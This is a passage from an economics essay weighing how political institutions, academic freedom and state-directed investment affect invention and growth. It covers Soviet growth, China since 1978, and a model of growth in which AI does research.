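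The 6 per cent gain is statistically borderline, and in the same data the 12-point move lowers patenting by about 30 per cent overall, although that estimate also misses the usual threshold for significance. The gains through the press and markets offset only about a sixth of democracy's negative direct effect. Yoon and colleagues therefore have some evidence that information matters to inventors, but not that democratizing countries end up with more inventions. If information is what matters, an AI model trained on the world's research could supply some of it in a censored country, unless the government censored the model too.

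Censorship may also do most of its damage in subjects that can embarrass the government, such as economics, without obviously harming engineering. Tayebi (2021), in *How Does Democratization Affect the Production of Knowledge?*, found that papers in the social sciences and business attracted more citations after democratization, but found no clear effect in other fields or in patenting. The study covered 129 countries but only 38 democratizations and 29 reversals, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on physics or engineering.

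Patents are a poor measure of much invention. Firms keep some methods secret, and many improvements in services or management never reach a patent office. Ahmed and colleagues consider patents a fair guide to invention in manufacturing but not in a whole economy. Patents also cost money and depend on courts to enforce them, so inventors in a new democracy with better judges might file more patents even if they invented no more than before.

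A bigger difficulty is that the estimates depend on countries that changed regime, few of which were near the technological frontier. The United States and Japan, two of the most inventive countries, were democracies throughout the years these studies cover. Long-standing democracies may well owe their inventiveness to freedoms they have had for generations, but comparing countries before and after a change of regime cannot detect this.

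### Freedom in universities

Academic freedom is closer to what Popper had in mind than elections are. In *Academic freedom and innovation*, Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues (2024) followed 157 countries from 1900 to 2015, using experts' ratings of how freely scholars could choose their research, share findings, run their universities and criticize the government. A rise of one standard deviation, about a third of the 0-to-1 scale, was associated with 41 per cent more patent applications two years later and 29 per cent more citations to those patents. With controls for income, population and migration, the increase in applications falls to about 32 per cent.

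These effects are much larger than any researchers have found for democratization, and probably too large. Audretsch and colleagues count patents by the country where the inventor applied, so foreign applications inflate the totals, as they did for Wang and colleagues. To guard against reverse causation, Audretsch and colleagues also predicted each country's academic freedom from its past academic freedom and, separately, from its past level of democracy. The estimated effect on citations was about 54 per cent with the first method and more than 200 per cent with the second. The second method is valid only if democracy affects invention solely through universities, and the gap between the two estimates suggests that democracy also affects invention in other ways.

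China is the obvious counterexample. It is among the countries with the most patent applications, yet it scored below 0.25 for academic freedom in 2021. Its score had fallen by 0.12 over the previous decade, but the American score had fallen by more, 0.15. Taken at face value, the estimate by Audretsch and colleagues implies that the American fall would reduce US patent applications by roughly 15 per cent. Free countries can evidently give up part of any advantage in invention even without AI.

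In *Academic Freedom, Institutions, and Productivity*, Berggren and Bjørnskov (2022) studied productivity growth instead of patents in up to 127 countries from 1960 to 2015. Academic freedom was associated with faster productivity growth, but only in countries with good enough legal systems. They suggest that entrepreneurs turn university research into products only when the law protects them. If so, automating research would not be enough to raise productivity in an autocracy that relied on private firms, because those firms would still have to risk money on the resulting inventions.

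*Academic freedom and creativity* (Sima, 2026) studies graduates who moved to the United States, and measures their creativity by the tasks their jobs involve rather than by patents. Graduates did more creative work if their home countries had reformed academic freedom. They all work in the same country, so better courts or richer employers at home cannot directly explain the difference, though a reform may change who emigrates. Reform also appears to have led students to stay in education longer and enter high-tech fields, so some of the apparent effect of freedom on invention may be an effect of schooling.

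### AI research under authoritarian rule

AI could be an exception to the rule that political control harms research. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, argue that censorship and surveillance make scientists less creative, but surveillance also gives the state huge datasets that it can pass to domestic firms to train AI. They expected the United States to keep its lead if progress came from new ideas, and thought China might overtake it if progress came mainly from more data.

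By Karpa and colleagues' count, China published more AI papers than the United States between 2015 and 2019. In a selection of leading science journals in 2020, however, it was well behind the United States and about level with Germany or Britain, each of which has a small fraction of its population. Karpa and colleagues see authoritarian institutions as a reason for this gap in quality. But China was also poorer than its rivals and had started later, and one year's ranking cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effects of censorship. The journals were also an odd choice for measuring AI research, because they included *Nature* and *Science*, which carry applications of AI to other sciences, while machine-learning researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences.

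A ranking from 2020 is too old to show how good Chinese AI research is now. It predates DeepSeek's success, for example. Surveillance also gives a state less of an advantage in AI than it seemed to in 2021, because police cameras supply excellent material for training face recognition, but language models learn mainly from text and code.

A better comparison would count papers at the main machine-learning conferences and record where their authors trained as well as where they work. A researcher who studies in Beijing and then moves to California adds to American output, and restrictions at home may be one reason for the move.

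## Soviet growth by forced investment

A country that invents little can still grow by building more factories. The Soviet Union did so for about forty years before its growth faded, and economists usually treat it as the standard case of extractive growth that ran out. How much AI could help a similar state depends on why Soviet growth faded. If the country ran short of people to operate its machines, AI might operate them instead. If managers had little reason to adopt better machines, or planners put machines where they were of little use, AI workers would help much less.

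### How the state raised investment

In 1928 the Soviet Union had few machines and a large rural population, much of which added little to output. Allen (2001), in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, puts the investment rate at 8 per cent that year and at over 20 per cent by the mid-1930s. The resources came from consumption, whose share of output fell from 73 per cent in 1928 to 64 per cent in 1950 and 55 per cent in 1980, according to Ofer's *Soviet Economic Growth*. Allen calculates that consumption per head still rose by about a quarter in the 1930s, mostly for people in towns, although earlier research had found almost no increase.

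Planners raised investment mainly by sending steel and machinery back to the industries that made them. They also gave each factory an output target and enough bank credit to meet it, even at a loss. This arrangement, which economists call a soft budget constraint, led factories to hire peasants whom a profit-seeking firm would have turned away. The state also forced farmers into collectives and took much of the harvest at low prices. Poor farm incomes, deportations and terror then drove more people into the towns.

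Allen simulated the 1930s with and without these policies. Without them, the capital stock outside farming would have reached 163 billion roubles in 1939. Favouring heavy industry raises that to 259 billion, adding soft budgets raises it to 318 billion, and adding collectivization raises it to 344 billion, almost exactly the actual figure. Collectivization probably caused more avoidable deaths than any other Stalinist policy, yet it added only about 8 per cent to the capital stock. The result depends on how Allen models peasants in a free food market. If it is roughly right, the state's control over investment contributed far more to growth than collectivization did.

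The table gives average annual growth in per cent, from figures that Ofer compiled and Allen reproduces. Productivity here means total factor productivity.

| Period | Output | Labour | Capital | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–40 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 6.8 | −0.4 |
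| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6.3 | −0.5 |

Nobody knows the exact growth rates. For the early 1980s, *Economic Growth and Slowdown* (Harrison 2002) compares an official figure of about 3.5 per cent a year with estimates of less than 2 per cent by the CIA and less than 1 per cent by Grigorii Khanin, a Soviet critic of the official statistics. But all three sources show a steep slowdown.

Harrison estimates that Soviet output per head rose from about a fifth of the American level in 1929 to a little over a third in 1973, when the catching up stopped. This fits poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's prediction that extractive growth stalls once a state has little foreign technology left to borrow. At a third of American output per head, the Soviet Union still had a great deal to borrow, so something must have kept it from adopting that technology or using it well.

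### Weak incentives to innovate

The economist Joseph Berliner, whose work Allen summarizes, blamed the way the Soviet system rewarded managers. A factory manager earned a bonus for meeting this year's output target, and installing a new process put the bonus at risk because the line had to stop for a while. Separate institutes did most of the research, often without asking factories what they needed, and the pricing rules gave buyers much of the gain from a better product. When Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wanted more oil, the country's main maker of oilfield equipment switched its research facilities to current production.

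But these incentives had existed for decades and did not suddenly worsen around 1970. Allen also notes that cement plants experimented with better kilns and chimneys despite the bonus system. He thinks the arms race better explains the timing, because the military took engineers and equipment away from civilian research. If this diversion caused the whole fall in productivity growth, it accounts for more than half of the slowdown.

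Even if incentives stayed the same, they could have done more damage as the economy changed. Ofer argues that cheap Western technology became harder to borrow and that the information planners needed grew much faster than the economy. Planners can order a hundred copies of a known tractor factory without inventive managers, but they need such managers to get a better tractor.

### Diminishing returns to capital

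The other main explanation is that the Soviet Union built machines faster than it could find people to run them. Allen reports that unfilled jobs on the first shift rose from 1 per cent in 1960 to 12.2 per cent in 1985. How much a shortage of workers matters depends on how easily machines can replace them, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 0.4 means that firms use 0.4 per cent more capital per worker when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of capital.

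Economists usually build this number into a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = A × [π × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − π) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the level of technology, π is the weight on capital and σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If σ is zero, capital and labour work only in fixed proportions, just as a second lorry is useless without a second driver. As σ rises, extra lorries become more useful without extra drivers.

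Suppose that capital and labour have equal weights, that A, K and L all start at 1, and that capital then grows 16-fold while technology and the number of workers stay fixed. If σ is 0.4, the exponent on capital is −1.5, and 16 to that power is 1/64. The bracket comes to 0.508, and raising it to the power −2/3 gives an output of 1.57, an increase of 57 per cent. If σ is 2, the exponent is 0.5, the bracket is half of 4 plus half of 1, or 2.5, and squaring it gives an output of 6.25, an increase of 525 per cent. When σ is 0.4, no amount of capital could raise output above 1.59.

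The actual increase was close to sixteenfold. The growth rates in the table imply that Soviet capital grew about fifteenfold between 1950 and 1985, while labour grew by about 60 per cent.

The example also shows why such growth squeezes consumption. Suppose that capital is initially worth two years' output and that 3 per cent of it wears out each year, the values Allen uses for the Soviet Union. After the sixteenfold increase, replacing worn-out machines takes 61 per cent of output if σ is 0.4, but only 15 per cent if σ is 2.

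The economist Martin Weitzman estimated in 1970 that the Soviet elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was about 0.4. Allen put Weitzman's production function and the historical investment rates into a simple growth model. The model reproduced both the rapid growth and the slowdown, and came within 10 per cent of actual income per head in 1989. It produces no slowdown if the elasticity is set to 1.

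Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, compared the Soviet Union with other countries and found that its growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world, given how much it invested in capital and education. High investment could not fully explain this poor growth, because capital had also grown faster than output in Japan and South Korea. They also fitted the production function to Soviet data for 1950 to 1987, allowing technology to improve at a different rate in each decade. Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, lists their estimates: an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 0.37, and technical progress of about 1.1 per cent a year in every decade. On these figures, growth slowed because each new machine added less to output, not because technical progress slowed. Easterly and Fischer found that defence spending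 did only modest harm.

Their result contradicts the productivity column in the table because the two calculations weight capital differently. The standard method gives capital a fixed weight of roughly a third. With that weight, combined inputs grew by 2.5 per cent a year in 1980–85, faster than output, so productivity appears to fall. But when the elasticity is below one, capital's weight shrinks as machines become plentiful. If the weight had fallen to 0.15, inputs would have grown by only about 1.5 per cent a year and productivity would have risen by 0.5 per cent a year.

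### Objections to the low elasticity

Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found a simple error in Easterly and Fischer's equation, which made the level of technology jump whenever its growth rate changed. For instance, if progress slowed from 2 to 1 per cent a year after the first decade, the equation would treat the country as having lost half the technology it had gained. Such jumps fit the data badly, so the equation favoured estimates with a nearly constant rate of progress. By Saul's account, Beare's correction raised the elasticity to 0.75 and showed technical progress falling from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1950s to −0.14 per cent in the 1980s. The margins of error also became much larger. Simon, in *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition*, reports Beare's view that we can infer from the data that technical progress slowed, but almost nothing about the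 elasticity.

Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the criticism but argued that a modified model still gave a low elasticity. Saul notes that this model also shows technical progress slowing sharply, so it no longer supports the claim that technology improved at a constant rate. Nakamura (2015), in *Productivity versus elasticity*, used a different method and also found both a low elasticity, about 0.25, and declining productivity growth. Saul's own replication gave an elasticity of 0.69 when she replaced the CIA's output and labour figures with newer ones. Nearly all the estimates fall below one, but they vary too much to show how much of the slowdown came from a shortage of workers.

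A low elasticity may not be unique to the Soviet Union either. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, which averaged 0.9. After correcting for the tendency to publish large, statistically significant results and giving more weight to better methods, they arrived at 0.3, with an upper limit of about 0.6. If that is right, machines were poor substitutes for workers in Japan too. Between 1950 and 1989, Japan's investment rate rose from 17 to 38 per cent and the Soviet Union's from 22 to 35 per cent, yet Japan ended with two and a half times the Soviet income per head. A low elasticity in both countries cannot explain why only the Soviet Union stalled, so Japan must also have made better use of its workers and machines.

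### Where the investment went

Allen thinks the estimate of 0.4 is an illusion created by waste. Fitting a production function requires assuming that firms choose the cheapest mix of capital and labour for the output they want, but Soviet firms did not. If a state spends heavily on equipment that produces almost nothing, capital rises while output barely moves, and a statistician will conclude that machines cannot replace workers.

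He finds two large sources of waste. From the 1960s the state began to invest in renovating old factories, although expanding an old steelworks cost 55 per cent more than adding the same capacity on a new site. Between 1975 and 1985 the capital stock in iron and steel grew by 55 per cent and employment by 9 per cent, but output rose by only 10 per cent. The state also insisted on producing its own raw materials, even as the accessible deposits ran out and mining moved to Siberia. In coal, 62 per cent more capital and a quarter more workers produced 4 per cent more output. Japan, which had little coal or ore of its own, bought both wherever they were cheapest.

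Allen argues that managers largely carried out the plans, but that the plans themselves made no sense. Kukić (2024), in *Technical change and the postwar slowdown in Soviet economic growth*, also points to wasted capital, treating the efficiency of labour and capital separately. Soviet labour efficiency moved closer to the American level during most of the postwar period, while capital efficiency fell, mainly because of buildings. Kukić suspects that labour shortages and poor investment policy left many buildings unfinished and idle.

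Some of the recorded capital may never have existed. Vonyó (2019), in *Why did socialist economies fail?*, found that Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland increasingly overstated their investment. If the Soviet Union did the same, its machines were more productive than the records suggest. Allen tested one correction, for hidden inflation in Soviet equipment prices, and it made little difference to his results.

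Some evidence also suggests that waste was limited. The blog Nintil quotes a review by the economist Peter Murrell in which no Soviet study put the gain from reallocating existing resources above 10 per cent of output. A gain of that size would not make up for fifteen years of slow growth. But such studies mostly measure how well an economy uses its existing factories, and may miss the cost of having built the wrong ones.

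### What AI would change

If AI did the work of clerks, engineers and supervisors, and robots did the manual jobs, a state could staff a new factory by building more machines. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) would rise from below one to above it. The state would be in a position similar to the Soviet Union's in 1928, when Soviet planning worked best because there was labour to spare and output could rise along with capital. The robots matter as much as the AI, because many of the jobs the Soviet Union could not fill were on the factory floor. If physical work still needed people, a shortage of workers would become the new bottleneck.

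Weak incentives would remain. A manager who earned a bonus for this year's output would still put off installing a better process, and a factory with unlimited credit would hoard computer chips as Soviet factories hoarded workers. Soviet mines had to shift five tons of rock for every ton of iron ore in 1977 and eight tons in 1982, and automation would not have changed that. Avoiding the extra digging would have required a decision to import ore, and an AI that could do the digging would not necessarily make such decisions better than Soviet planners did.

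Misallocating capital would also reduce output more. In the example with sixteen units of capital, wasting a tenth of them lowers output by about 0.2 per cent if σ is 0.4, because there are too few workers to use them. If σ is 2, the same waste lowers output by 8 per cent. An extractive state with good AI could therefore avoid the stall in growth that the Soviet Union suffered and still fall behind a free country that invested as much and chose its projects better.

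## China's growth since 1978

The Soviet Union stopped catching up with the United States when its output per head was a little over a third of the American level. China reached 30 per cent of the American level in 2023, and its growth has been slowing since 2007. China is therefore the most important current test of the claim that growth stalls in extractive states. AI cannot have had much effect on China's growth in most of the years since 1978.

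### What Acemoglu and Robinson predicted

In *Understanding Prosperity and Poverty*, the final chapter of their 2012 book, Acemoglu and Robinson predicted that the Communist Party and the economic elite would most likely keep a tight grip on power for several decades. In that case, they wrote, "growth with creative destruction and true innovation will not arrive", and China's high growth rates would "slowly evaporate".

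Acemoglu and Robinson's example was Dai Guofang, who began building a large private steelworks in 2003 with the support of local party bosses. Beijing halted the project the next year and had him arrested. He spent five years in jail and home detention before a court convicted him on a minor charge. In their view, his real offence was competing with state-sponsored companies without permission from higher up.

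In an interview with Ingwerson, *'Why Nations Fail': Will this be China's century?*, Acemoglu expected China's income per person to level off at less than half that of the United States or Western Europe. China was then on course to reach about 40 per cent of the American level in the 2030s, roughly the point at which further progress becomes very difficult for an economy that imports its innovations.

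Slower growth would not confirm the forecast, because other theories predict it too. The forecast would clearly fail if China's income per head passed half the American level while the Communist Party kept its monopoly on power. China would pass that level around 2040 if its income per head grew three percentage points a year faster than America's, but not until the 2070s if it grew one point faster. The forecast could fail sooner if technology developed in China became the main source of the country's growth.

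They made an exception to their prediction for the case in which China opened up politically first. That exception matters less now because Xi Jinping has concentrated power since 2012. Political opening could not plausibly explain continued growth, so China is a fairer test of their prediction than it seemed when they wrote.

### Growth and productivity

Chinese growth peaked at 13 per cent in 2007, according to Zhu's *China's Productivity Challenge* (2024). *From rapid growth to slowdown* (2026) notes that the government's 2023 growth target of around 5 per cent was the lowest in thirty years. The 2026 target is lower, at 4.5 to 5 per cent, as Li reports in *China's GDP expands 4.6% year-on-year in the first nine months of 2026* (2026). Growth in 2026 was 5 per cent in the first quarter, 4.3 per cent in the second and 4.5 per cent in the third, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands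 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026).

*The Neoclassical Growth of China* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao, 2026) has the best comparison of income per head. It uses the Penn World Table, a dataset that adjusts for price differences between countries.

| Measure | Period | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 1978–2007 | 9.5% a year | Zhu |
| Output growth | 2020–24 | about 4.8% a year | *From rapid growth to slowdown* |
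| Output growth | January–September 2026 | 4.6% | Xinhua |
| Income per head relative to the US | 1978 | 2.6% | Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues |
| Income per head relative to the US | 2023 | 30% | Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues |
| Total factor productivity growth | 1978–2007 | over 4% a year | Zhu |
| Total factor productivity growth | 2007–22 | about 1% a year | Zhu |

China did not grow the way the Soviet Union did. Productivity supplied more than 4 of the 9.5 points of annual growth before 2007, against 1.6 of 5.7 points in the Soviet Union during the 1950s. Even that understates its importance, because better technology raises output and part of the extra output goes into new capital. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues allow for this with the following equation, in which capital's share of income is one half:

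growth of income per head = 2 × productivity growth + growth of the capital–output ratio + growth of the employed share of the population

For 1978 to 2023 the terms are 2 × 3.05, 1.30 and 0.27, which add up to about 7.7 per cent a year, and productivity accounts for roughly 80 per cent of that. Zhu reaches a similar conclusion with a simulation in which the rise in the investment rate from 15 to 25 per cent between 1990 and 2007, measured in constant prices, added only about one percentage point to annual growth. Acemoglu and Robinson attributed China's growth to rapid investment and borrowed technology, and these figures suggest that borrowed technology mattered much more than investment.

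The size of the slowdown is disputed. The tenth edition of the Penn World Table showed Chinese productivity shrinking between 2009 and 2019 and ranked the country 83rd of 118. The eleventh shows it growing by 2.3 per cent a year, the sixth-fastest rate in the world. The Economist's *Xi Jinping's focus on total factor productivity reshapes China economy* explains that the new edition adopted China's official output figures. Earlier editions used estimates by Harry Wu of Peking University, who measures industrial output by physical quantities such as tonnes of coal and metres of cloth. For services such as finance and health care, Wu assumes that output per worker does not grow, while the official figures imply growth of 5 to 6 per cent a year.

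Robert Inklaar, one of the economists who run the table, replies that tonnes and metres are poor measures of output in a sophisticated economy, and that output per worker in such services has grown by more than 2 per cent a year in at least seven countries. This is a fair criticism of Wu's figure of zero, but it gives little support to the official figure of 5 or 6 per cent. Other researchers also doubt the recent totals. BBVA Research's *A shift-share analysis of productivity growth* (2026) mentions an estimate by the Rhodium Group, a research firm, that China's economy shrank in 2022. Autocracies also tend to overstate growth, which is another reason for caution.

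All these estimates put productivity growth well below its earlier rate of more than 4 per cent. Wu's figures make China look like the Soviet Union of the 1970s, while the official figures show it still catching up faster than almost any other country.

### How long fast growth usually lasts

A slowdown in China would have been likely under any institutions. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, compared countries' growth in one decade with their growth in the next. A country that grew one percentage point faster than average in the first decade typically grew only 0.2 to 0.4 points faster in the second. They applied this pattern to China and predicted that income per head would grow by 5 per cent a year from 2013 to 2023 and by 3.3 per cent a year in the decade after. The OECD was forecasting 6.6 per cent a year up to 2030 at the time.

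They also listed 28 episodes in which a country's income per head grew by more than 6 per cent a year. The median episode lasted nine years, and median growth afterwards was 2.1 per cent. By 2010 China had kept up such growth for 33 years, longer than any other country in the data. China's official growth in 2026 is still above their forecast for the decade, especially per head, because the population is falling.

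Acemoglu and Robinson expected growth to run into trouble around middle income, but Pritchett and Summers found that a country's growth rate matters far more to its risk of a slowdown than its income does. For a country with China's 2011 income and average growth, they put the chance of a marked slowdown at 4.5 per cent. At China's actual growth rate, the chance was 14.4 per cent. With that same growth rate and an income of $20,000 a head, close to the level at which the risk peaks, it was only slightly higher, at 15.7 per cent.

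Their argument is also a problem for institutional theories in general. A country's institutions usually change slowly, while its growth rate varies a lot from decade to decade. Institutions that stay the same can't explain much of that variation, so they probably affect the level of income more than its growth over ten or twenty years.

Pritchett and Summers think that authoritarian rule makes a sudden collapse in growth more likely. A company that relies on a friendly official instead of the law may do very well until the official loses power, and then its investors have to start again. China has so far avoided such a collapse, and its growth has instead declined over almost two decades.

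Becoming democratic might not have kept China growing quickly either. Pritchett and Summers looked at 22 large moves towards democracy that followed above-average growth. Growth fell after 21 of them, and the average change across all 22 was a fall of 3.5 percentage points. But much of that fall would probably have happened anyway. These countries had been growing by 4.8 per cent a year, against a world average of about 2. If countries normally keep 30 per cent of such a lead, growth would have dropped to about 2.8 per cent without any change of regime, which accounts for 2 of the 3.5 points.

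### Comparing China with its neighbours

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues compare China's growth with that of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, starting from the year each country's income per head reached Japan's 1950 level. That was 1995 for China, 1972 for South Korea and 1961 for Taiwan. Almost thirty years after its starting year, China had nearly the same income per head as Japan and Taiwan had at that stage, and somewhat less than South Korea had.

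Japan was a democracy throughout, South Korea and Taiwan became democracies along the way, and China remained a one-party state, yet their economies grew along much the same path. This similarity counts against the view that political institutions determine growth. China arguably should have grown faster than its neighbours, because it started later and had better foreign technology to copy, but it has caught up less with the United States than they had at the same stage.

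Forecasts based on China's neighbours vary widely with the point at which the comparison starts. The main projection by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues assumes that China's productivity will follow the path its neighbours took from the same number of years after take-off. Their catch-up had largely ended by then, so China's productivity barely rises from its present 44 per cent of the American level, and its income per head reaches only 38 per cent of the American level by 2100. But the neighbours were much closer to the American level when their catch-up ended. If China instead follows the path they took from when they were as far behind as it is now, its income per head reaches 75 per cent.

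Acemoglu's forecast of less than half therefore holds under the first projection but not the second. Neither projection includes politics, but institutions could influence which one comes true by affecting whether China keeps absorbing technology as its neighbours did or stops much earlier.

### Reform from below

China may have grown because it was less extractive than it looked. Acemoglu and Robinson largely accept this about the economy, though they think extractive politics made reform harder. The Communist Party had also governed under Mao, when productivity fell from 26 per cent of the American level in 1956 to 20 per cent in 1961, according to FRED's *Total Factor Productivity Level at Current Purchasing Power Parities for China* (2026).

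Many of the reforms started locally, often without permission. In 1978 some villagers in Anhui and Sichuan secretly and illegally gave up collective farming and divided the work among households. Provincial leaders saw harvests improve and let the practice spread. By the end of 1981 it covered 45 per cent of the country's villages, and Beijing adopted it as policy only then.

Zhu tells a similar story about Zhucheng, a small city in Shandong. A 1992 audit found that 103 of 150 municipal enterprises were losing money. The mayor, Chen Guang, restructured all 282 of the city's state and collective enterprises and sold most of them to their own staff. Critics called him "Selling-out Chen", but Vice Premier Zhu Rongji inspected the results and decided the method could work elsewhere. The national reform that followed produced about a fifth of China's productivity growth between 1998 and 2007.

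The economist Chenggang Xu calls this system regionally decentralized authoritarianism. Beijing appoints and promotes local leaders but lets them run their own economies and compete with one another. A province can try an idea without risking the whole country, and its neighbours can copy the idea if it works. This provides some of the experimentation that Acemoglu thinks top-down systems lack.

The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang argues in *The 2024 Nobel Laureates are not only wrong about China* (The Ideas Letter, 2024) that politics changed too, because Deng Xiaoping brought competition, accountability and partial limits on power into one-party rule, including a norm of collective leadership. Ang also objects that the room for catching up explains little, because every poor country had it and few grew like China. The United States was not very inclusive when it industrialized either,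 since most of the gains and rights belonged to white men. This suggests that partial inclusion could be enough for China as well.

Acemoglu and Robinson could answer that partial inclusion lasts only as long as the ruler wants it to. Ang's own account supports them, because Xi dismantled Deng's limits fairly easily. Zhu dates the economic reversal earlier, to 2007, when Beijing began to favour top-down policy and mobilizing national resources. After that, fewer reforms came from below, and productivity growth fell by about three-quarters.

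### Scaling up and inventing

China makes most of the world's solar panels, lithium-ion batteries and electric cars. Xinhua reports that output of lithium-ion batteries rose by 39.5 per cent in the first nine months of 2026 and output of industrial robots by 29.1 per cent. These figures do not measure invention. But Chinese electric cars have taken customers from older carmakers, including joint ventures part-owned by Chinese state companies, and this is the kind of creative destruction that Acemoglu and Robinson said would not arrive.

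The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey offers a way to reconcile this with the theory. He argues in *How Progress Ends* (2025) that decentralized systems are better at exploring new technologies and centralized ones at scaling up technologies that already work. Nobody knows beforehand which new idea will succeed, so it helps to have many investors making different bets. In an interview with the World Economic Forum (2026), Frey recalls that the investment firm Bessemer Venture declined to back Google in the 1990s. Google could ask other investors, which it could not have done if one office had controlled all the money. Once a product works, the main task is building factories, power lines and supply chains, which a government can coordinate quickly.

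Solar panels and batteries fit this pattern fairly well. Researchers in the United States, Britain and Japan developed the original technology, and Chinese firms made it cheap. This took more than copying. Reducing the price of a battery year after year requires many inventions on the factory floor, and a firm that keeps doing it eventually has no more advanced producer to copy.

Official support has also damaged good companies. The port-crane maker ZPMC, founded in 1992, learned to build cranes by taking foreign machines apart. It won customers by delivering its cranes fully assembled, on a ship its founder had bought and refitted. By 2008 it had 70 per cent of the world market. The next year it merged with a struggling state-owned firm and came under state control. The government encouraged it to build four offshore drilling platforms, and state banks gave it cheap loans. ZPMC found buyers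 for only two of the platforms, and Zhu writes that most of its crane profits now go towards covering the losses.

Broader evidence suggests that China is less inventive than its exports imply. Zhu cites research by Chang-Tai Hsieh and Pete Klenow, who found that most Chinese technological change between 1991 and 2016 came from improving products that advanced economies had created, while most American change came from new products. But their data end before Chinese carmakers and AI companies made much of their progress. Xinhua reports an official estimate that "new growth drivers" supplied over 40 per cent of growth in 2026, but doesn't say which industries the term covers.

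If Chinese inventions were driving the whole economy, productivity growth should have picked up. No long-run estimate through 2023 shows that it has.

### Possible causes of the slowdown

China's workforce has fallen by more than 20 million since 2016, but this explains little of the slowdown so far. Zhu simulated growth from 2007 to 2022 assuming that employment never fell below its 2014 level and the investment rate kept rising, and found that average growth would have been less than half a percentage point higher. With productivity growth of 3 per cent a year, it would have been 2.7 points higher. Ageing will matter more later, mainly for the total size of the economy. If the population eventually shrinks by 1.7 per cent a year, as the UN projects, total output can fall while income per head rises.

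Property and debt matter more. After the 2008 financial crisis Beijing ordered a huge stimulus, and much of the money went into housing and infrastructure that earned poor returns. Brandt, Litwack and colleagues (2024) find that this investment lowered the return on capital. Paul Krugman argues that productivity slowed because the economy shifted towards real estate, where productivity rises slowly. The economist Noah Smith, who discusses this argument on his blog Noahpinion, thinks it is only part of the explanation.

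The evidence from manufacturing supports Smith. Brandt and colleagues found that productivity growth slowed there too, which a shift from manufacturing to housing construction cannot explain. They also found that few firms entered or left the market. State-owned factories stopped catching up with private ones in productivity after 2007.

China's property boom is hard to separate from its institutions. Local governments financed much of the construction by selling land and borrowing through companies they controlled, often for reasons other than profit. But Japan and the United States have also had disastrous property booms, so a boom alone is not evidence of extractive institutions.

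Growth began to slow about five years before Xi took power, so his personal rule cannot have started the slowdown, although it may have made it worse. Frey points out that productivity growth has also slowed in Britain, the rest of Europe and the United States, and that fewer new firms are entering the market in both America and China. Some of the causes may therefore have nothing to do with Chinese politics.

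The property bust now provides a natural test of why China's productivity is weak. 中国网's *中国发布丨国家统计局* (2026), a government news site's account of the full statistical release, reports that property investment fell by 20.6 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. If real estate was the main problem, productivity should recover as money and workers move elsewhere. If productivity stays weak, the cause is more likely to be how the state treats firms.

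Private investment fell by 10.4 per cent over the same period, or by 6.7 per cent excluding property. Total investment outside property fell by 4.2 per cent, so private firms cut back more than the state did. Industrial profits rose by 15.7 per cent in the first eight months. Firms that earn more but invest less may be afraid of losing what they build. They may also see too few customers, since retail sales of goods grew by only about 1 per cent. The firms making the profits may also not be the ones cutting back. Comparing provinces that had similar property busts but treated private business differently would help to distinguish fear from weak demand.

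### How much this counts against the theory

China's record most undermines the claim that true innovation would not occur under extractive politics. Chinese firms have reached the technological frontier in several large civilian industries and compete in them for customers abroad, which the Soviet Union never did on that scale. The claim could still hold only for radically new products or for the economy as a whole.

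China's growth has not contradicted the claim about income so far, but it has not yet been a hard test of it. China is still below the income level at which Acemoglu expected copying to stop working, and its growth has slowed about as much as Pritchett and Summers would expect of any country after such a boom. Its growth from here should be more informative. In data for 2008, Pritchett and Summers found only two countries, Oman and Singapore, that had incomes above a third of the leading country's without a long record of democracy, though the data leave out most other oil states. If China joined them, it would be a far more important exception than either.

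China's own history fits the theory better than the comparison with its neighbours does. Productivity grew fastest when villages, cities and private firms could experiment without the central government's approval, and slowed when the central government took back control. This fits the argument that growth needs experimentation and open competition, though it does not show that these require elections.

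## Growth when machines do the research

Soviet and Chinese leaders could raise investment by decree, but they could not order people to have good ideas. AI that does research would let governments partly buy invention, because computers and electricity could do work that until now only scientists and engineers could do. A state that raises money well but tolerates little criticism might then keep growing after it ran out of foreign technology to copy. It would still have to spend the money well, and judging by the mathematics of growth, waste could do more harm than before.

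### How economists model invention

Economists describe invention with an idea production function, an equation that relates new technology to existing technology and research effort. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, use a version close to this one:

growth of A = c × R^λ / A^β

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. Existing ideas help researchers, since nobody could design a jet engine without knowing some metallurgy. But earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries, so later ones need more training and bigger teams. The number β measures how much harder progress becomes on balance. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth that a given amount of research produces. The number λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5,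 a country needs four times as many researchers to double its growth rate.

Until now R has meant people. Technology can grow at a steady rate only if research effort grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, which gives

long-run growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R

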